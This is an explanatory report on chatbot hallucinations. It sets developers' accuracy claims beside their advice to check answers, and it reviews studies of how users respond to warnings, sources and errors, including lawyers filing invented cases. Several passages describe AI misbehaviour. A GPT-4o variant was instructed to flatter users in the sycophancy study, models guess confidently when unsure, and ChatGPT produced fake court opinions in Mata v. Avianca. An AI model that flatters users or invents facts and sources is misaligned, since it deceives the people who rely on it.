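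The table's figures also hold only if the model's confidence is accurate. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after post-training, which makes it harder to decide when the model should decline to answer. But Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's activations help predict whether its statements are true, and developers could use this. A model that could better distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones would withhold fewer correct answers at any given error rate. In the example, a model that could tell which of its answers with 60% confidence were wrong could still give the 18 correct ones.

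Declining to answer when unsure doesn't prevent the errors a model makes with high confidence. If hundreds of web pages list an outdated registration deadline, for example, a model may give that date confidently, and it may repeat popular misconceptions in the same way. Developers can reduce these errors with search and better data, though Kalai and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to guess will still guess when a search finds nothing.

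Most guessing on questions where a model has little idea of the answer is a defect, and removing it would lose few correct answers. Invented references and miscounted letters are also worth fixing, and fixing them need not make a model decline more questions. The inherent limit concerns answers that are probably right but might not be. Any chatbot that gives such answers will sometimes be wrong, but withholding them would deprive users of many correct answers. Developers can only choose how much error to accept for a given use. A chatbot could use a lower confidence threshold for a pub quiz than for medicine, or give its best guess and say how unsure it is.

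## How do developers' claims of reliability fit with their advice to check?

Developers advertise their chatbots as more and more accurate, and they also tell users to check the answers. The claim and the advice are compatible, since a chatbot that is right nineteen times out of twenty is impressive and still needs checking. They conflict when developers promote a chatbot for a use they tell people to avoid in their terms of service, or when checking an answer takes as much work as the chatbot was supposed to save.

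### What OpenAI promises and advises

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. According to the launch post, GPT-5's answers with web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of the older GPT-4o. Users can't tell from this relative figure how often to expect an error. For example, if one in five of GPT-4o's answers contained an error, about one in nine of GPT-5's would.

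LatestLY reported that about 10% of GPT-5's responses were incorrect, in an article on The Verge's interview with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. At that rate, if errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Turley said OpenAI would keep advising people to double-check "until we are provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains", and he expected them to use ChatGPT more as a second opinion than as their main source of facts.

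That is a very demanding condition. A chatbot could outperform every pharmacist on drug interactions and still carry the warning because it was worse than a plumber on boilers. Users can therefore learn almost nothing from the warning about how reliable the chatbot is on a given subject, and the warning can stay the same for years while the models improve.

OpenAI was still giving similar advice in late October 2026, well after it had replaced GPT-5. Its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* recommends using ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source" and checking important information. It tells users to always verify quotes, data, technical information and references to outside documents, which covers most of what people want from a factual answer. It also warns that the model may sound confident when it is wrong, so users can't rely on its tone to decide what to check.

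OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, go further than advising users to check. Users must evaluate every output for accuracy "before using or sharing" it, and they use it at their "sole risk". On a literal reading, someone who cooks a recipe from ChatGPT without checking it has broken the terms. OpenAI does not promise that the service is accurate, and it caps its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.

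The terms also forbid using an output about a person to make important decisions about them, including medical ones. Yet the GPT-5 launch post described the model as OpenAI's best so far for health questions, though it added that ChatGPT doesn't replace a medical professional. The rule may be meant mainly for people who make decisions about others, such as employers and lenders. It is less clear how it applies to a patient who asks about a lab result and then decides whether to see a doctor.

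### The Copilot clause

Microsoft (2025) stated in its terms for the consumer version of Copilot, effective 24 October 2025, that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. The same terms covered uses that people wouldn't usually expect of an entertainment product, including shopping through Copilot and "Actions", which are tasks that Copilot carries out for the user and for which the user is "solely responsible". Microsoft also required users to cover its losses if their use of Copilot led to a claim against it, whereas OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations in its terms.

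The wording dates from 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* described the service as "for entertainment purposes" and told people not to use it for "advice of any kind". By October 2025, Microsoft had narrowed the warning to important advice, but had also changed the description to "for entertainment purposes only".

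The clause spread on social media in April 2026, and some people took it as a sign that Microsoft had no confidence in its product. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reported that a Microsoft spokesperson called the clause "legacy language" that no longer reflected how people used Copilot, and said the next update would change it. Windows Central also noted that OpenAI's terms contain a similar warning. But OpenAI's wording is less odd, because it tells people not to rely on ChatGPT alone, while Microsoft's denied that Copilot had any serious use.

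It is unclear whether Microsoft has since removed the entertainment clause. Microsoft's *Updates* summarises changes to the company's general services agreement that took effect on 30 September 2026, including a new name for the agreement's Copilot section and a clarification of which versions it covers. It doesn't mention the clause, but the clause belonged to the separate Copilot terms, so its removal might not have been listed there.

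Some of the criticism mixed up two products. Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'* contrasted the clause with chief executive Satya Nadella's praise for Microsoft 365 Copilot on an earnings call in January 2026. But the October 2025 terms excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot unless a particular app said otherwise, so Nadella was mostly praising a product that the clause didn't cover. Users could easily miss this distinction, which has become harder to see. In a document of 10 November 2026 about Copilot for individuals, Microsoft (2026) says Copilot works inside Word, Excel and Outlook, helps people move "from idea to finished work", and can send email and schedule meetings for them.

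In the same document, Microsoft encourages users to double-check facts before acting on them. It takes Copilot's performance to mean, broadly, that the application "performs as users expect", rather than that its answers are accurate, because two people can disagree about how useful the same answer is. This definition makes sense for a poem but works badly for a registration deadline, because a voter who gets last year's date in a clear, polite answer has received what they expected and may never report a problem. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, false answers satisfied people more than refusals did, which suggests that user satisfaction can favour the wrong behaviour.

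### Google, Anthropic and xAI

When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it cited the model's score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, as great progress in factual accuracy. The same month, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC that people should not "blindly trust" the output of AI tools. The score supports his warning, since the model failed to answer more than a quarter of the questions correctly. But the test questions are difficult, so that share would be a poor estimate of how often Gemini gets everyday facts wrong.

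Anthropic said in November 2023 that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as the version before it. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI models probably hallucinate less often than people do, though in more surprising ways. Surprising errors are a good reason to check, because a rough sense of what a tired colleague is likely to get wrong doesn't prepare people for a chatbot that explains a court ruling correctly and then invents its date. Anthropic has told users in its consumer terms not to rely on an output without independently confirming that it is accurate.

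The gap between claims and advice was widest at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When Musk introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, he said it was better than PhD level in every subject on academic questions. xAI warned in its terms that Grok's output could contain hallucinations and might not accurately reflect real people, places or facts. Musk's claim was about difficult exam questions, and a model can do well on those and still get a shop's opening hours wrong. But the phrase "PhD level" encourages people to trust the model as they would an expert, who would normally know when to admit uncertainty.

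### Warnings have moved out of the answers

Some early critics wanted blunter warnings. In April 2023, Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that the most direct harm language models were doing was misleading users, and that new users needed to learn as soon as possible not to trust the models for facts. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all put a permanent line near the text box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

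Warnings inside chatbots' answers have almost disappeared, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI on 500 medical questions. It also tested models that can read images on 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. For both tests, it counted the answers that included a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor.

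The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images. The researchers estimated that the rate for questions dropped by 8.1 percentage points a year (R² = 0.944, p = 0.028). That estimate is rough, because the statistics appear to come from a straight line fitted to only four yearly averages, and the 2022 average comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The overall fall is much more certain, because the models in between also fit it. GPT-4 included disclaimers in 16.5% of its answers, GPT-4 Turbo in 14.7% and Grok Beta in 6%.

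The older warnings were also better targeted than a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen, which is the same whatever the user asks. GPT-4 added a warning to 43.7% of its answers about mental health and 24.3% of those about symptoms and treatment. But the models didn't always include one where an error would be most dangerous. Across the study, warnings appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and only 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions.

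The decline in disclaimers could be reasonable if the answers had improved enough. Many people find being told in every reply that a chatbot is not a doctor irritating, and a warning attached to everything conveys little. But the study of medical disclaimers did not show that the models had become accurate enough to do without them, and developers still say in their terms that they have not.

### What independent tests found

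In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, and 31% of answers had serious faults, such as a missing source or one that didn't support the claim. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

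The 45% includes answers that were correct but badly sourced, although it is often read as the share of false answers. The 20% with a major accuracy problem is closer to an error rate. Broadcasters have an interest in the result, because chatbots compete with them for readers, but they published their criteria. The test used the free versions from May and June 2025, and developers have since replaced those models. Still, a 20% rate of major accuracy problems is far from what one would expect of a PhD-level expert. Sources help only if someone opens them, and Microsoft accepts in its November 2026 document that Copilot may misrepresent even authoritative web pages.

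Companies that sell chatbots to lawyers have made stronger promises. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its product avoided hallucinations by relying on its own legal database. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested such products with 202 legal questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on 43%.

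These researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's promise could still hold in a narrow sense, because a linked citation can lead to a real case while the sentence next to it misstates what the court decided. A lawyer who read only the word "hallucination-free" would probably check less, even though the promise didn't cover whether the answer described the decision accurately, which is what the lawyer would most need to check. The products did perform better than GPT-4, but the companies exaggerated the improvement.

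A chatbot can identify medical conditions much more accurately on its own than people do when using it. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some users left out symptoms, and some didn't pick the right suggestion from the several they received. A developer could truthfully advertise the 95%, but a patient would learn very little from that figure.

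Claude Fable 5.2 gave fewer wrong answers than the older GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis's test, which suggests that newer models make fewer factual errors and supports the developers' claims of progress. Their advice to check answers still applies, because a person who gets one of the remaining wrong answers has no more warning than before.

### One wrong claim in twenty

A figure for average accuracy can mislead because people often use a whole answer, not one claim from it. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is

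0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Such answers will contain one error on average, and nearly two-thirds will contain at least one. The table gives the chance that an answer is entirely correct for other lengths and levels of accuracy.

| Chance that each claim is right | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.7% | 99% | 94% | 86% |

For a 20-claim answer to be entirely correct 95% of the time, each claim would have to be correct slightly more than 99.7% of the time. A developer that raised the accuracy of each claim from 95% to 99% could fairly say it had removed four-fifths of the errors, but almost one in five 20-claim answers would still contain at least one.

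Real errors often come in groups. If a chatbot relies on a bad source, half the claims in one answer may be wrong and none in the next nine. The average accuracy is still 95%, but 90% of the answers are wholly right. So users can't work out from accuracy per claim, the figure that sounds best in an announcement, how often a full answer will be free of errors. The 36% illustrates this and is not a prediction about any actual chatbot.

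### Do the two messages conflict?

Developers can reasonably defend making both statements. A claim about accuracy describes thousands of answers taken together, while the advice to check applies to the single answer a user is reading. Similarly, weather forecasters can be proud of their record and still advise hikers to pack a coat. Omitting the warning would be less honest, and if developers didn't mention their progress, people would be left with an outdated idea of what chatbots can do.

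The advice to check important information is also sensible as far as it goes. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × harm if it goes unnoticed > cost of checking

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and checking it takes $5 worth of the user's time. If acting on a wrong answer would cost $20, the expected loss is $1, and the check isn't worth making. If it would cost $2,000, the expected loss is $100, and the check is clearly worth making. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate everything, whatever the stakes, while the advice on its help page takes the stakes into account.

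But a user needs all three numbers to apply the rule, and usually knows only one or two. People can often judge how much harm a mistake would do, but they generally don't know how likely the chatbot is to be wrong about their particular question, because developers publish averages and the chatbot's answers all sound equally confident. The effort of checking also varies widely. A voter can confirm a registration deadline on an official website in a minute, while a patient who has asked what a scan report means might need a radiologist.

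The main objection to the advice is that people tend to ask about things they don't know, so the person who has to find the error is often the one least able to recognise it. A doctor would notice a drug dose ten times too high, while a worried parent might not. Checking also uses up the time that the chatbot saved. At three minutes per claim, checking an answer with 20 claims takes an hour and, on average, finds one mistake. OpenAI presents some of its tips on responsible use alongside the promise that its models help people work more efficiently, which is true only if they don't have to check very much.

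A developer can often reduce errors with much less total work than users can, because one repair helps every user, while a million users who each check the same wrong date repeat the same work. The developer could also try to use the model's activations to mark the two or three most doubtful claims in an answer, so that the user could concentrate on those. But the developer can't do everything, because it doesn't know whether someone wants a drug dose for a patient or for a crime novel, and only the user knows how much depends on the answer.

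The objection is therefore strongest against general warnings. Asking a lawyer to open a cited case is a fair division of work when the chatbot provides the link. But a patient who is told only that the chatbot can make mistakes has no specific way to act on the warning, which is also hard to reconcile with advertising the same chatbot for health questions.

### What regulators have done

Regulators have treated missing warnings and exaggerated claims as separate problems. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, addressed the first in June 2025, when it opened an investigation into DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly, immediately and intelligibly that its chatbot could hallucinate. It closed the case around the turn of the year after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. Closing a case with commitments doesn't establish that the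 company broke the law. Because the case was about what DeepSeek told its users, the company could resolve it without making the chatbot more accurate.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. In a settlement in September 2024, Pieces agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures and to tell customers about the product's known or reasonably knowable harmful uses. It paid no fine and denied wrongdoing.

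A claim of less than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries is very hard to support. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe hallucinations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. The word "severe" matters as much as the number, because the company can lower the rate by counting fewer errors as severe. Requiring a definition and a method is therefore a useful remedy even without a fine.

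The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has held AI companies to the ordinary rule that a company needs evidence for what it advertises. DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although an independent test had found it 53% accurate on general text. The FTC's order forbids Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

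These American cases concerned specialised products and testable claims. A regulator would find it harder to act on a claim that a chatbot is like a PhD-level expert, because there is no agreed test for it and American law allows companies some vague boasting. Strict enforcement against precise figures could encourage developers to publish fewer of them. A better outcome would be to require, as in the Texas settlement, that a company that gives a number also say what it counted and how.

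## How do users respond to errors and to the advice to check?

Advice to check an answer prevents harm only if people follow it and find the error. General warnings have mostly had small or undetectable effects on what people do with a chatbot's answers. Links to sources have worked better, although most people in the main experiment on links never opened one. Lawyers have more reason than most people to check, but some still file documents that cite invented cases, more than three years after the first famous example.

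### Doubting, checking and finding the error

Suppose a chatbot gives a voter the registration deadline from the last election. The voter may doubt the date but not look it up, or may look it up on a page that is just as outdated. A voter who finds the right date still has to act on it. People can also reject a correct answer without checking it.

Researchers often fail to distinguish between doubting a chatbot's answer, checking it and relying on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and separated skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). It also distinguished attempted from successful verification. By its classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined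 skepticism. When a warning leaves people's decisions unchanged, a study that measures only reliance usually can't show whether people ignored the warning, doubted the answer without checking it, or checked it and missed the error.

A warning can also make many more people doubt an answer but barely change their decisions. If 30% of people doubt a wrong answer, one in five of those doubters checks it, and four in five of those who check find the error, about 5% of people find it. A warning that raised the share of doubters to 60% would increase this to about 10%, and a study of a few hundred people could easily miss the difference.

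Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to add, had the weakest and most mixed effects. Source links and noticeable contradictions made people less likely to accept wrong answers. More specific information about errors also looked promising. In one experiment, people caught more errors when they were told where the AI system tended to fail. In another, researchers matched the confidence of a chatbot's wording to the model's internal confidence, which brought users' confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy.

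Most of these studies used quizzes, searches or simulated advice, so they may not show how customers treat a company's own chatbot. None compared topics within one experiment, so it is unclear whether people check a medical answer more carefully than, for example, a film recommendation.

### What warnings change

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning ChatGPT shows users. They gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with signs of two possible illnesses. The students chose a diagnosis, then read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT arguing for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

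The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this result supports. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval includes both a halving of the odds of switching and a more than twofold increase. Both diagnoses also fitted each case, so switching was not clearly a mistake.

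Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same standard ChatGPT warning on a misleading article. In their first experiment, with 603 American adults, people read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had generated most of the text. The warning, placed after the article, had no significant effect on people's trust in AI or on their agreement with the article's claims. A longer passage before the article, explaining why AI-generated text can mislead, lowered trust but not agreement.

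In a second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues added a correction that called the article's arguments misleading and outlined criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations. The longer warning reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that a correction works better than a detailed warning. People who got both agreed with the claims about as much as people who had never read the misleading arguments. A developer can't easily copy this approach, because it would have to know which of its chatbot's answers were false.

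A simple reminder did better in the experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the contents of two photographed jars, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw a reminder to verify the advice, some saw the model's least certain words highlighted, and some got reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. A control group got the advice alone.

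The researchers looked at cases where the advice contradicted a person's own answer, and calculated

share of good advice people followed ÷ share of bad advice people followed

On the logic questions, the control group followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, a ratio of 1.17. A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell good advice from bad. With the reminder, people followed 71% of the good advice and 44% of the bad, which raised the ratio to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Highlighting uncertain words reduced the share of bad advice people followed to 38%, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice (52%).

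The reminder did change behaviour on the logic questions, although Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That change is the best result for a general warning among these experiments, but it is fragile because it depends on two questions and only just reached statistical significance among many comparisons. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, or people's accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect as users get used to it, a problem known as alarm fatigue. This seems especially likely for a notice that stays under the text box for years.

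### A warning about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure, sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some people saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. A more detailed one warned that it might agree with users who were wrong, and the most detailed added that this can harm relationships and wellbeing.

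The basic banner had no detectable effect. The two detailed banners lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered their rating of its objectivity by 0.11. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The detailed banners lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than they lowered perceived objectivity. These smaller effects were not statistically significant, but their confidence intervals extend to about 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers set in advance as the smallest effect worth finding. So the banners may have slightly influenced how people judged themselves. The evidence against an effect on willingness to repair the relationship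 is stronger, at least for the most detailed banner.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects how people consciously assess a chatbot, whereas flattery works by making them feel understood. None of the banners reduced that feeling. People may also believe that flattery sways others but not themselves. These results don't apply directly to false facts, because people can check a voting deadline against an official record, but they can't check who was right in a family quarrel that way.

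### Sources that people don't open

Links give people a way to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

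| Theta's answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, though more than two-thirds still accepted a wrong answer that came with sources.

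Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened one for all four answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Opening a source seemed to help, but people who did so were still wrong more often than right. These sources were real and mostly accurate, so links to irrelevant or invented pages would probably help less.

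People were also more careful when an explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This is awkward for developers, because a model that writes more coherently gives people fewer signs that it is wrong.

### Why people skip the check

Checking takes time, and it doesn't always find the error. It pays when

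chance of an error × loss if it goes unnoticed × chance that the check finds it > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer would cost a user $100, and a check takes $3 worth of time and always finds the error. A check saves an average of $5 if the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, but only $1 if it is wrong 1% of the time, so it is worth making only in the first case. A sensible user will therefore check a more accurate model less often.

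Users can end up acting on more errors with a better model if they stop checking its answers. A user who checks every answer from the worse model, at a cost of $3 each, never acts on a mistake. If the same user doesn't check the better model, they act on one wrong answer in every hundred and lose an average of $1 per answer. They are still $2 better off per answer, so skipping the check isn't necessarily laziness.

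A check that finds only half the errors saves $2.50 at a 5% error rate, which is less than the check costs. This gives people who know little about a subject less reason to check. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who opened sources spent about a minute longer on a question, and when Theta was wrong they were right about 13 percentage points more often. By a rough estimate, a user who gained that much from checking a chatbot that is wrong one time in 20 would have to open sources for about 156 answers, spending more than two and a half hours, to avoid acting on one error. The real benefit could be larger or smaller, because people chose whether to open sources, and doing so also helped some of them accept right answers.

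Users who weigh only their own losses check too little when someone else bears part of the loss, as a lawyer's client or a doctor's patient may. If an error costs $100 and the user pays only $20 of that, a check at a 5% error rate saves the user $1 on average, but saves $5 across everyone affected. The user will therefore skip a check that costs between $1 and $5, even though it is worthwhile overall.

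Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom question what a cooperative partner tells them unless something prompts them to. A full explanation also makes an answer feel complete. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65.3% of people were inclined to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to confirm. They may therefore check least when mistakes are hardest for them to notice on their own.

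### Training and experience

Expertise helps people find errors, but experts can still miss them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

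Everyone in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. It does show that a chatbot's errors still lowered the performance of trained people who had other resources available. The 14-point average includes three cases without planted errors, so the harm in the three cases with errors was probably greater.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which experience partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The product was simulated and was not a chatbot. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the readers to trust it, and a run of good answers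 might have the same effect on a chatbot's users.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings show how well awareness of chatbot errors protects users outside an experiment. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also produced. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the cases instead of correcting the record.

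The case became famous. Willison (2025) wrote that he had hoped the story would "inoculate" many lawyers against similar mistakes, and called that assumption naive. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began a database of such cases in April 2025. The count was 129 that spring, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's (2026) *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

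The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It misses errors that nobody noticed. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Some of those people may never have heard of *Mata*. Lawyers are a fairer test of awareness because they have a professional duty to check and can often confirm with a quick search that a case exists.

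Some lawyers have failed to correct their filings even after a court pointed out the errors. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who filed a corrected brief that contained more invented cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that some of his quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 but did not sanction his firm, which had a policy on AI and had trained over 200 staff.

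Both of these lawyers had been warned. In the second case, confirming that the cited decisions existed would not have caught the error, because the decisions were real but the lawyer had misdescribed them. Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, offers free tools that compare citations with court records, which makes it easier to confirm that a decision exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify both that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately.

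The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives Charlotin's figures as 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. But the database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, and these figures account for only about 700 of them. Charlotin is probably still finding older cases, so the counts for the latest quarters may rise.

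If the fall is real, it may be due to something other than awareness. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Lawyers are also using AI more. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer invented cases from more users would mean that the risk per use had fallen substantially.

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and check properly, so the database can't show how many errors awareness has prevented. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The count shows only that publicity, training and fines have not stopped lawyers from filing AI errors. In June 2026, AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* quoted a judge who had fined a lawyer $1,000 and written that ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse".

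Unlike court filings, scientific papers often have no opposing side with a reason to look for mistakes. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### How people explain an error

How people respond to an error depends partly on what they think caused it. Someone who blames a badly worded prompt will probably rephrase it and ask again, which may produce a different answer but is not an independent check. A user who blames a faulty product has reason to switch to another chatbot, and one who blames a careless company has reason to complain. Someone who thinks all chatbots make things up has reason to check the next answer, whichever chatbot it comes from.

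The experiments on warnings mainly measured trust and reliance, not blame, so they give only indirect evidence about these explanations. When participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment described what made them reject an answer, 45 mentioned a conflict with the sources, 29 a lack of sources, 28 a lack of explanation and 19 a contradiction. Conflicts and contradictions are good reasons for doubt, but the researchers had removed sources and explanations from right and wrong answers alike. A lack of them therefore didn't indicate whether an answer was accurate, and people who took it as a sign of a faulty chatbot were responding to the answer's presentation.

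Spearing and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people don't automatically blame AI in general for one bad text. Participants read a misleading article attributed to ChatGPT, and those who also read a correction did not trust AI-generated information significantly less than those who saw none. Among participants who had first read why AI systems make such errors, however, the correction lowered trust further. The explanation may have led them to see the article as typical of AI and not as an isolated mistake, but the researchers did not ask them about this. Participants also read an article written to mislead, which differs from getting a wrong answer to their own question.

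Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which consumers who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because they were more likely to see it as magical. Such people might also check its answers less and be more surprised by its errors, but the research measured receptiveness, not responses to mistakes.

Professionals also disagree about causes. According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts have treated invented citations as a lawyer's failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in a tool. Charlotin, who has seen more of these cases than almost anyone, calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". Both can be right, since a better model would have invented fewer cases and a careful lawyer would have caught the rest. Judges have to decide what the lawyer should have done, while Charlotin is explaining why the numbers changed.

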